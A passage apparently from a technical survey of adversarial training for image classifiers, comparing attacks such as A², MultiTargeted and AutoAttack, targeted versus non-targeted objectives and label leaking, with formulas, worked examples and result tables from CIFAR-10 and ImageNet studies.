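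*A²* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the gradient steps but trains a small model to choose them. At each step, the model picks one of seven operations, including the FGSM step, a step along the raw gradient, versions of both with momentum, random noise, and doing nothing. It also mixes five step sizes. Ten steps allow $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, sequences of operations, which is too many to try them all. Instead, the small model takes the current gradient as input, scores the options for that image, and is trained by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss after every batch. PGD and FGSM with a random start are special cases of this method.

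A² produces slightly stronger attacks than PGD. One fixed CIFAR-10 network kept 53.2% accuracy after twenty steps of A², compared with 53.8% after twenty steps of PGD and 53.3% after a hundred. Crafting examples with ten steps of A² took about 7% longer than with PGD.

Training with A² raised a wide residual network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.0% to 48.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 84.5%. The network lost more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness, and a developer might get a similar trade-off from ordinary PGD by enlarging the budget.

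### Crafting without the true label

The perturbation from a non-targeted attack can reveal the true label. With a one-step attack, the network may learn to identify the class from the pattern of the perturbation instead of the image. Researchers call this label leaking, and it shows up during training as higher accuracy on adversarial examples than on clean ones.

One way to avoid it is to leave the label out of the attack. Virtual adversarial training searches for the change that moves the model's output probabilities furthest from those for the clean image, measured by KL divergence, and penalises that difference. The TRADES attack described earlier works on the same principle. Because the search uses only the model's predictions, it also works on unlabelled images.

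Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, crafted the examples for a whole batch together. The network turns each image into a list of features, and the difference between a clean image and an altered one is one minus the cosine similarity of their features. The optimal transport distance between the clean and altered batches is the smallest total difference over all ways of matching their images. Feature scattering alters the images, within the usual perturbation budget, to make this distance as large as possible. The model then trains on the altered images with their true labels.

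Suppose a batch has two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an attack swapped these features, each image would move to the other's position. But the matching with the smallest total distance would pair each clean image with the altered version of the other, and that distance would be zero. The attack therefore gains nothing from the swap and has to move the batch as a whole to new positions in feature space. Zhang and Wang argue that this produces more varied training examples than an attack that always moves images toward the decision boundary.

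The reported robustness did not survive stronger tests. Zhang and Wang's CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 60.6% at 8/255, and Croce and Hein measured 36.6% with AutoAttack. Their results for each attack show where the difference came from:

| Attack on the feature-scattering network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy loss | 64.4% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 59.1% |
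| Improved PGD, rescaled margin loss | 49.0% |
| FAB, towards nine wrong classes in turn | 38.5% |
| Improved PGD, rescaled margin loss, towards nine wrong classes in turn | 37.3% |

Leaving out the label may well prevent label leaking, but the network still has masked gradients. It resists attacks that maximize the cross-entropy loss far better than it resists the others, so its gradients on that loss are misleading. Its accuracy under the full AutoAttack is 7.4 points lower than that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

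### Sampling from a distribution

PGD returns one change per image. Adversarial distributional training looks for a whole distribution $p$ of changes with a high average loss:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[\text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst change, and the method would reduce to the usual min-max objective. Bai and colleagues list 29.4% for the method on CIFAR-100, under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

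Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, have a different goal. They want to raise probabilistic robustness, the share of random changes that fail to fool the model. They describe adversarial examples near an image $x$ by the distribution

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto \exp\left(-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c_2\,\text{loss}(x', y)\right)$$

which favours images that are close to the original and have a high loss. There is no hard budget, only a penalty on distance. To draw an example, the method starts from an image of pure noise and takes 100 steps that lower the distance and raise the loss, with a little random noise at each step (a procedure called Langevin dynamics). It then gives each example in the batch a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\text{loss}}$, so that extreme examples count for less, and updates the network on the true labels.

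The method rests on a theorem about random changes. In simplified form, the share of them that the model withstands is at least

$$1 - \frac{\text{average loss under random changes}}{\text{smallest loss on any misclassified input}}$$

When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under random changes is 0.14, the model must classify at least about 80% of the altered copies correctly.

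Taken literally, the theorem supports training on random changes, which is simpler than the method and is the direct way to lower the average loss under such changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that their weights, with β equal to $c_2$, lead to the same gradient in the limit. With those weights, an example with a loss of 2.14 would get about 43% of the weight of an example with a loss of 0.14. The researchers found that such weights nearly eliminate the hard examples in a batch of different images, so they set β to 0.001 instead of 0.42. This raises the ratio to 99.8%, so the examples are weighted almost equally.

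The sampling is also less random than the theory assumes. At the step size of 0.3 used in the experiments, exact Langevin sampling would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 to every pixel, but the experiments used 0.001. In practice, the procedure is close to an ordinary gradient search with a distance penalty.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for ResNet-18. PGD used twenty steps and a budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the share of random changes that each model withstood, estimated from 100 changes per image at two noise scales.

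| Training | Clean | PGD | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| FGSM | 87.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Robustness to random changes and robustness to worst-case attacks can differ widely. The network in the FGSM row withstood 59.9% of the larger random changes but almost no PGD attacks. Compared with PGD training, the probabilistic method gained 3.6 points against the larger random changes but lost 13.3 points under PGD, a loss Zhang and colleagues call a "nominal decrease". They didn't run AutoAttack, which could only lower the worst-case figures.

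On a larger network, MART nearly matched the probabilistic method at the larger noise scale (81.9% against 82.2%) and did better under PGD (46.8% against 31.9%). The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, training on random noise, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training raised probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

The weighting has mixed support. Without it, one CIFAR-100 network withstood 64.0% of larger random changes, down from 67.1%, while another showed no difference. The drop may be due to chance, since the weights are almost equal and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. Training took about seven minutes per epoch on one high-end graphics processor, or nearly 12 hours for the full 100 epochs. The method may suit a system that must handle accidental noise, but it is a poor choice against an attacker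 who searches for the worst change.

### Combining crafting strategies with other methods

These strategies change which point near the image the model trains on, usually within the budget, without changing the training label. Most of them can therefore be combined with a different training loss. Friendly training has versions for TRADES and MART, and Xu and colleagues got better results from A² with TRADES than with plain PGD training. With TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.0%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points instead of falling.

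## Targeted and non-targeted attacks

Most of the attacks described so far are non-targeted, meaning that they try to cause any mistake. A targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. For example, someone who wears printed eyeglass frames to get past a face recognition system may need the system to identify them as a specific employee. The choice between these goals changes only a label and a sign in the attack's formula, but it has a much larger effect on how often the attack succeeds and what a reported accuracy means.

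### Definitions

A non-targeted attack on an image $x$ with true label $y$ solves the inner maximisation of the min-max objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

A targeted attack picks a wrong label $t$ and looks for the allowed change that lowers the loss on $t$ most:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, t;\, \theta)$$

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, define the attacks this way and use the same PGD update for both, with a negative step size for targeted attacks.

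A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any label other than $y$, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts $t$. The loss is only a proxy for these conditions, so a targeted attack can make $t$ far more probable and still fail because another class keeps the highest score.

Papers differ on which label a non-targeted attack should move away from. Mądry and colleagues use the true label, whereas Helland and VanHoudnos use the model's prediction. The two labels are the same when the model classifies an image correctly. When it misclassifies an image, an attack that moves away from the prediction may correct the mistake, as the TRADES attack can.

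### When each attack can succeed

Within a given perturbation budget, a successful non-targeted attack exists exactly when a successful targeted attack exists for at least one wrong label. If a non-targeted attack alters a panda photograph so that the model classifies it as "gibbon", the altered photograph is also a success for a targeted attack aimed at "gibbon". Conversely, every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted attack, because the target label is wrong.

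The margin loss expresses this as an equation:

$$\max_{\delta}\, \max_{t \ne y}\, (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\, \max_{\delta}\, (z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is one non-targeted search. The right side runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The two sides are equal because the order of the maxima doesn't matter. A positive value means some allowed change fools the model. The equality is guaranteed only for perfect searches. Gradient searches are imperfect, so the two versions can follow different paths to different points.

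With only two classes, as in a detector that sorts files into malicious and harmless, targeted and non-targeted attacks are equivalent. If $m = z_t - z_y$ is the logit of the target class $t$ minus that of the true class $y$, the loss on $y$ is $\log(1+e^{m})$ and the loss on $t$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so raising the first and lowering the second both mean raising $m$. FGSM and $\ell_\infty$ PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so they take identical steps in both versions.

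The gradients can still differ in length. With logits of 4 for panda and 2 for gibbon, the loss on "panda" changes by 0.12 per unit of $m$ and the loss on "gibbon" by 0.88. A targeted attack that followed the raw gradient would therefore move about seven times as far per step as a non-targeted one.

### Success rate and accuracy

Two measures of a targeted attack are easy to confuse. The targeted success rate is the share of images that the model classifies as the chosen label $t$, while accuracy under targeted attack is the share that it still classifies as the true label $y$.

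Suppose an attack alters 100 panda photographs to try to make a model classify them as "ostrich", and the model classifies 30 as "ostrich", 50 as "panda" and 20 as "gibbon". The targeted success rate is 30% and the model's accuracy is 50%. The 20 photographs classified as "gibbon" are errors by the model, but they don't count as targeted successes.

Targeted success rate and accuracy under the same attack therefore only loosely constrain each other. A success rate of 30% is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 70%. Neither score gives the accuracy under a non-targeted attack, since a model may classify an image correctly when the attack targets "ostrich" but not when it targets "gibbon". The ImageNet results of Balaji and colleagues, for example, come from attacks that target random wrong classes, so a non-targeted test could well give lower accuracy.

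### Choosing the target

The label $t$ usually comes from one of the four target rules in the record: random, least likely, nearest (the most probable wrong class), or all. Under the "all" rule, an image counts as robust only if the model withstands the attack on every wrong class.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the least-likely rule in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They found non-targeted attacks adequate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes look quite different. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including several breeds of sled dog, and a non-targeted attack may only turn one breed into another. Targeting the least likely class produces more serious mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an airplane. Each step of their attack changes pixels by one brightness level to reduce the loss on that class, with 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels.

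In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attack every wrong class and report the easiest target for the attacker (the "best case"), the hardest (the "worst case"), and a random one (the "average case"). Choosing the nearest or least-likely class is a way to guess the easiest or hardest target with little computation, because it needs only the model's output on the clean image. Attacking every class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes there.

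### A worked example

A small linear classifier shows how much the target can matter. It has three classes and takes two numbers as input. Each class has two weights, and its logit is the sum of the inputs multiplied by those weights:

- Class A has weights (2, 0).
- Class B has weights (0, 2).
- Class C has weights (−1, −1).

The input is (0.6, 0.4) and its true class is A. The logits for A, B and C are 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 56%, 38% and 6%, so B is the nearest target and C is the least likely. The attacker can change each input value by at most 0.2.

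To target B, the attacker lowers the first number and raises the second. To target C, the attacker lowers both, because C has negative weights on both. For the non-targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on A, about (−0.94, 0.69), and follows its signs, lowering the first number and raising the second.

| Attack | Altered input | Model's answer | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
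| None | (0.6, 0.4) | A | 0.58 |
| Aimed at C, the least likely class | (0.4, 0.2) | A | 0.65 |
| Aimed at B, the nearest class | (0.4, 0.6) | B | 0.98 |
| Non-targeted | (0.4, 0.6) | B | 0.98 |

The attack targeting C raised C's probability from 6% to 13%, as intended. But it lowered the logits of A and B by the same amount, so A's logit stayed 0.4 above B's. More steps wouldn't help, because (0.4, 0.2) is already the best allowed point for C. Changes just over 0.1 are enough to produce the answer B, but producing C takes changes of more than 0.55.

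If this input were the whole test set, accuracy would be 100% under the least-likely rule and 0% under the nearest rule. The random rule would give either result with equal probability.

The nearest rule can also fail, because the most probable wrong class may be impossible to reach. Suppose a fourth class, D, has the same weights as A but a constant 0.1 subtracted from its logit. An attacker following the rule would target D, which has the highest logit of the wrong classes at 1.1. But D's logit would stay 0.1 below A's whatever the input, so the attack would fail, while B would be as easy to reach as before.

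### Which kind of attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner call non-targeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. They describe a non-targeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way to run a targeted attack for every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input. Power here means what the attacker can achieve, since an attacker who can force any label can also cause an arbitrary mistake.

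Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, cites the report on a 2017 contest for the opposite view. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the contest, whose final round had 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. According to Lindqvist, Kurakin and the other organisers found targeted attacks, even worst-case ones, much weaker than non-targeted ones. The word "even" is misleading, because Lindqvist also defines the worst case as the target that is hardest to reach, which should make it the weakest attack of all.

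A targeted attack with a single target label usually causes fewer mistakes than a non-targeted attack, because it is harder to make a model predict one chosen label than any wrong label. An attack that tries every label as the target and keeps the best result does not have this disadvantage.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder some labels are to force than others. On an ordinary MNIST network, their $\ell_2$ attack forced the chosen label on every image they tried, but the average size of the change was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. An attacker with a budget of 3 could therefore fool the network on many images but fail to force most of the labels.

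Part of the reason may be that a robust network responds to features that people can see. Helland and VanHoudnos altered a photograph of a bird so that classifiers would label it a ship. As they allowed larger changes, the image made for an adversarially trained network gradually came to look like a ship, while the one made for an ordinary network still looked like a noisy bird. If the attacker has to add visible features of the target class, a target very different from the original class will need a larger change.

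An attack aimed at a single difficult target can still cause many errors in an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues tested Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the least-likely attack made it misclassify most of them even at fairly small perturbation budgets. The choice of target matters more when a model can withstand attacks toward some targets but not others.

To find out whether an attacker can cause any mistake, a developer should try every label as the target and score each image by the most harmful result. Averaging over attacks can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the best defences in the 2017 contest correctly classified more than 90% of all adversarial images, but no defence had a worst-case score above 53.6%.

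### The weak targeted attacks in "Target Training"

Lindqvist tried to settle the dispute by experiment. The paper is mainly about a defence that puts two copies of each image into the training batch and gives the second copy an extra label. The final layer then adds the probabilities of the two labels. An attack that looks for the smallest change is supposed to find the extra label at the original image and stop there. The "target" in the name refers to these extra labels, not to targeted attacks.

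The comparison of attacks used an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.3%. For the targeted attacks, Lindqvist chose an incorrect target label at random. The table shows the network's accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | Random target | Non-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_2$, high confidence | 85.7% | 7.9% |
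| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_\infty$ | 72.7% | 23.6% |
| PGD, budget of 8/255 | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| FGSM, budget of 0.3 | 46.4% | 17.6% |

Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker and used non-targeted ones for the main tests. The PGD row is plausible, since a fixed budget is often too small to reach a random label. The $\ell_2$ rows look more like failed attacks. If 84.0% of the images kept their true label, the attack forced the chosen label on at most 16.0%. Carlini and Wagner report a 100% success rate for the same attack on ordinary networks, including a CIFAR-10 network with 80% clean accuracy. Their attack has no fixed budget, so it can keep enlarging the change until the target label appears.

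A shorter search is unlikely to explain the difference. Lindqvist ran 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000, but Carlini and Wagner, who ran 10,000, found that 1,000 usually gets within 5% of the best result. The non-targeted version of the attack also worked well on the same network.

The high-confidence row is even stranger, because accuracy rose by 1.4 points although this version requires the target's logit to lead all others by 40. A targeted attack can accidentally correct a misclassified image if it pushes the image towards a third class and the image lands in the correct class on the way. For accuracy to rise, the attack must have corrected more images than it caused the model to misclassify. The targeted success rate would have exposed the problem immediately, but Lindqvist reports only accuracy.

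Some of the non-targeted results are also doubtful. The undefended MNIST network kept 90.7% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, and exactly the same accuracy under one-step FGSM. By contrast, the ordinary MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of one-step examples.

The paper also contains a counterexample. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 76.2% under non-targeted PGD but 34.5% under PGD with random targets. If both figures belong to the same network, the targeted attack was much stronger there, and the true robust accuracy can't be above 34.5%. These experiments therefore support only the claim that a random target is often harder to reach within a budget.

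### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned the "try every label" principle into an attack called MultiTargeted. It is a non-targeted attack made of targeted searches:

1. List all the wrong classes.
2. For each class $t$, start PGD from a random point within the budget and climb $z_t - z_y$.
3. Repeat from new random points if the computing budget allows.
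4. Count the attack as a success if any run makes the model give any wrong label.

Ordinary PGD on the margin loss follows whichever rival class is ahead at the current point, and that can be the wrong one to follow. Suppose an attacker can choose a single value δ between −1 and 1, and the rivals' leads over the panda are

$$z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}} = -0.5 + 0.3\delta, \qquad z_{\text{ostrich}} - z_{\text{panda}} = -0.5 - 0.8\delta$$

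The gibbon class can never win, because its lead is still −0.2 at δ = 1. The ostrich class wins at δ = −1, with a lead of 0.3. But the gibbon class is ahead of the ostrich class for any positive δ, so an attack that starts there moves to δ = 1 and fails. A random start is positive half the time, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each rival class and always succeeds.

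Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss in this example because it accounts for both rival classes. An attack that uses it moves towards the ostrich from any start below about 0.89, or 95% of the range, but can still fail.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear model if it has at least one run per wrong class and the set of allowed changes is convex (any straight line between two allowed changes stays inside the set). Each lead $z_t - z_y$ is then a linear function with no lower local maxima, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The highest of these maxima is the maximum of the margin loss. An attack that climbs the margin loss directly can stop at a lower local maximum, because the slope of the loss changes where a different wrong class takes the largest lead.

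On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found a mistake in 96.2% of the cases where one existed. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.4% when only one was. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD may miss more of their mistakes.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better. They expected MultiTargeted to work well if the network is close to linear within the perturbation budget. MultiTargeted cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.0%, the best result on the public leaderboard at the time. On their MNIST network, carefully tuned ordinary PGD did slightly better, cutting accuracy to 88.2%, compared with 88.4% for MultiTargeted.

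### The cost and benefit of trying every label

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) compared three attacks on one CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with extra unlabelled images. Their MultiTargeted attack used 200 steps and 20 random starts for each of the nine wrong classes. The last column gives the total gradient steps per image.

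| Attack | Accuracy left | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM repeated 20 times | 63.65% | 20 |
| PGD, 20 starts | 61.10% | 4,000 |
| MultiTargeted | 56.30% | 36,000 |

MultiTargeted took nine times as much computation as PGD and found mistakes on another 4.8% of the images. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Uesato and colleagues also tried PGD with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each. That makes 100,000 steps per image, almost three times as many as MultiTargeted, but it did slightly worse than PGD with 20 starts of 200 steps.

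The gap may be unusually large for this network because Uesato and colleagues used the margin loss both in training and in the PGD test. Later experiments, described above, found that training on the margin loss inflates accuracy in PGD tests that use the same loss. Moving from repeated FGSM to MultiTargeted lowered this network's accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the original network of Mądry and colleagues and 5.8 points for a new version trained with the margin-loss attack.

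The stronger attack can also change how methods compare. One network trained with 100,000 unlabelled images scored 59.4% under repeated FGSM, 2.3 points above TRADES. Under MultiTargeted the two were practically equal, at 52.64% and 52.58%.

The number of gradient steps grows with the number of classes. With the same settings, an ImageNet photograph would need about four million. Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Attacking ten such classes takes 40,000 steps, but may miss a class with a lower logit that the model could be made to predict.

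### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines targeted and non-targeted searches in one fixed test. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Part | Goal | How it searches | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Non-targeted | PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy loss | One, of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Targeted | The same, with a rescaled margin loss | Nine, of 100 steps |
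| FAB-T | Targeted | Smallest change that reaches the target's side of the boundary | Nine, of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Non-targeted | Random changes, no gradients | One, of 5,000 queries |

APGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the user does not have to tune it. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

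The rescaled margin loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the toy classifier's panda, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would not change the classifier's predictions, but the cross-entropy gradient would almost vanish, and an attack that relied on it could stall. DLR would still be −0.5, because the factor of 10 cancels.

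The targeted version replaces the strongest rival with the chosen class $t$ and changes the denominator:

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

With the old denominator, an attack targeting the third-ranked class would have a zero gradient. For the panda and the ostrich, the ratio would be (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1, and would stay at 1 as long as the panda ranked first and the ostrich third.

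APGD-T and FAB-T target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, so the test follows the "all" rule. On ImageNet they are nine of the 999 wrong classes, a limit that keeps the amount of computation independent of the number of classes. The non-targeted attacks in the test can still find misclassifications into the other 990.

Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks after comparing them with non-targeted versions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy more than the non-targeted version in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB did so in 29 of 32. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine runs per image and the others had five. But more random starts hardly helped PGD in tests by Uesato and colleagues, so the extra runs probably explain little of the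 difference.

The CIFAR-10 results below separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the targets. They include networks already discussed, as well as 2020 defences by Kim and Wang and by Pang and colleagues.

| Network | Cross-entropy, non-targeted | DLR, non-targeted | DLR, nine targets | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 55.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
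| Uesato and colleagues | 60.2% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| MMA | 50.1% | 50.3% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.6% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Pang and colleagues' network, changing the loss caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy under attack, and adding targets hardly mattered. For MMA, the new loss did not strengthen the attack, but adding targets lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. APGD-T and MultiTargeted both reduced the accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' network to 56.3%, but APGD-T took only 900 gradient steps per image, compared with 36,000 for MultiTargeted.

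MNIST is an exception here too. Non-targeted APGD was stronger than targeted APGD on six of nine networks, and non-targeted FAB was stronger than targeted FAB on eight. This didn't affect the choice of attacks for AutoAttack, because Square Attack was the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. APGD-T was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while APGD-CE was 89 points behind on one model.

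Defences that add randomness to the model need a different version of the test. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise and used only non-targeted losses, of which cross-entropy gave the best results. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can make them fail.

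## Training on targeted examples

A developer can craft training examples with a targeted attack and still train the model on the correct labels. This seems odd because an attack with a single target usually causes fewer mistakes than a non-targeted one, and the min-max objective requires the most harmful example. Researchers first adopted targeted training on ImageNet, mostly for reasons other than attack strength.

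ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, so a non-targeted attack may only change the predicted label from one dog breed to another. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks for both training and testing, and they cite advice from Athalye and colleagues that accuracy under targeted attack is the more meaningful measure on ImageNet. Researchers had also found a fault in one-step training, called label leaking, that appeared only when the attack used the true label.

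### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM examples. Altering images by 16 brightness levels with FGSM raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 87.0%.

Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network had learned to recognise FGSM's simple, predictable change to the pixels. They define a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an example crafted with the true label but misclassifies one crafted from the same image without that label.

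Label leaking had been present since the first FGSM experiments. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks corrected, so accuracy under attack still looked as low as expected.

The effect disappeared with an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps produce more varied patterns. It also disappeared with a one-step attack that did not use the true label and required much less computation than the iterative one.

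### Least-likely and random targets

Kurakin and colleagues compared two targeted one-step attacks, one aimed at the least likely class and one at a random class, with other one-step methods after 90,000 training steps. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy under FGSM in the last two columns.

| Examples used in training | Clean | 2 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
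| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| One step, random target | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| One step, least-likely target | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Random signs, no attack | 76.5% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Label leaking inflates the scores of the network trained on true-label FGSM. The two rules for choosing the target class perform almost equally well, and both look much better than no adversarial training.

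Training on the attack that uses the predicted label gave almost no protection, which is puzzling because this attack is identical to FGSM on every image that the network already classifies correctly. Hiding the true label therefore can't fully explain why the targeted methods scored so well.

Kurakin and colleagues used the least-likely class as the target in their main experiments. They altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave each a weight of 0.3, so altered images made up about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a new limit on pixel changes for each image, up to 16 levels, because networks trained with a fixed limit were robust only to changes of that size. Training this way raised accuracy under the one-step least-likely attack at 16 levels from 29.5% to 73.9%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a percentage point.

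### Leaking without the true label

The remedy was less reliable than it first seemed. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using the same one-step least-likely method. Its accuracy was 95.2% on FGSM examples perturbed by 16 levels, higher than its 92.3% on clean images. The network had never trained on a pattern crafted from the true label, so it can't simply have memorised which pattern goes with which answer.

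This may be partly because a targeted step still depends heavily on the model's current prediction. For the toy classifier's panda, with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, a step that lowers the loss on "ostrich" pushes the three logits in the direction (−0.87, −0.12, 0.98), so it lowers the panda logit almost as strongly as it raises the ostrich logit. Since the model's prediction is usually right, the perturbation still pushes strongly away from the true class.

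Na and colleagues altered images by increasing amounts and measured the correlation between the loss gradients at the altered and clean images. In their adversarially trained networks, the correlation dropped quickly and was slightly negative for FGSM changes between about 1 and 3 levels. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so FGSM overshoots. They also found that the gradients at FGSM examples and least-likely examples are similar, which would explain why training on one protects against the other.

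The evidence is limited to averages over 128 images and a correlation just below zero, which Na and colleagues offer as a possible cause. But it is consistent with the network's poor performance against a stronger iterative attack, which was non-targeted and cut accuracy to 9.2% with a budget of only 4 levels. High accuracy under one-step attacks and very low accuracy under iterative ones is also the pattern seen in catastrophic overfitting, so some of what researchers called label leaking was probably gradient masking.

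Na and colleagues' own method adds iterative examples crafted on a network that has already had adversarial training, and penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and its altered version. With both changes, accuracy under the iterative attack at 4 levels rose to 42.5%. Accuracy under FGSM at 16 levels fell from 95.2% to 69.1%, well below the clean accuracy of 91.5%, so the network no longer did suspiciously better on attacked images than on clean ones.

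### One-step targeted training against iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues had already seen that their ImageNet networks failed against iterative attacks. These are the accuracies at 16 levels:

| Attack in the test | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step least-likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely target | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least-likely target | 0.7% | 1.5% |
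| Iterative, non-targeted | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The figures for the non-targeted iterative attack are misleading. Any mistake that a targeted attack causes also counts as a success for a non-targeted attacker, so the trained network's accuracy against such an attacker can't be above 1.5%. The non-targeted attack left accuracy at 23.2% only because its search missed changes that the targeted search found. Relying on that figure alone would overstate the network's robustness about fifteenfold.

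Kurakin and colleagues saw no benefit from training on iterative examples and suspected that it would need much larger models. They were somewhat reassured that these examples transferred poorly between models. Among iterative least-likely examples that fooled one ImageNet network, 9% to 15% also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% for FGSM examples. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have had trouble using the most damaging attack.

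### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues got multi-step adversarial training to converge on ImageNet. They trained on a mix of clean images and targeted PGD examples for about six days. The resulting network had 3.9% white-box accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples.

They then added a penalty on the distance between the logits of each clean image and its altered version, and called the method adversarial logit pairing. For a batch of $m$ pairs, the loss is

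$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(x_i + \delta_i) \right\|_2^2$$

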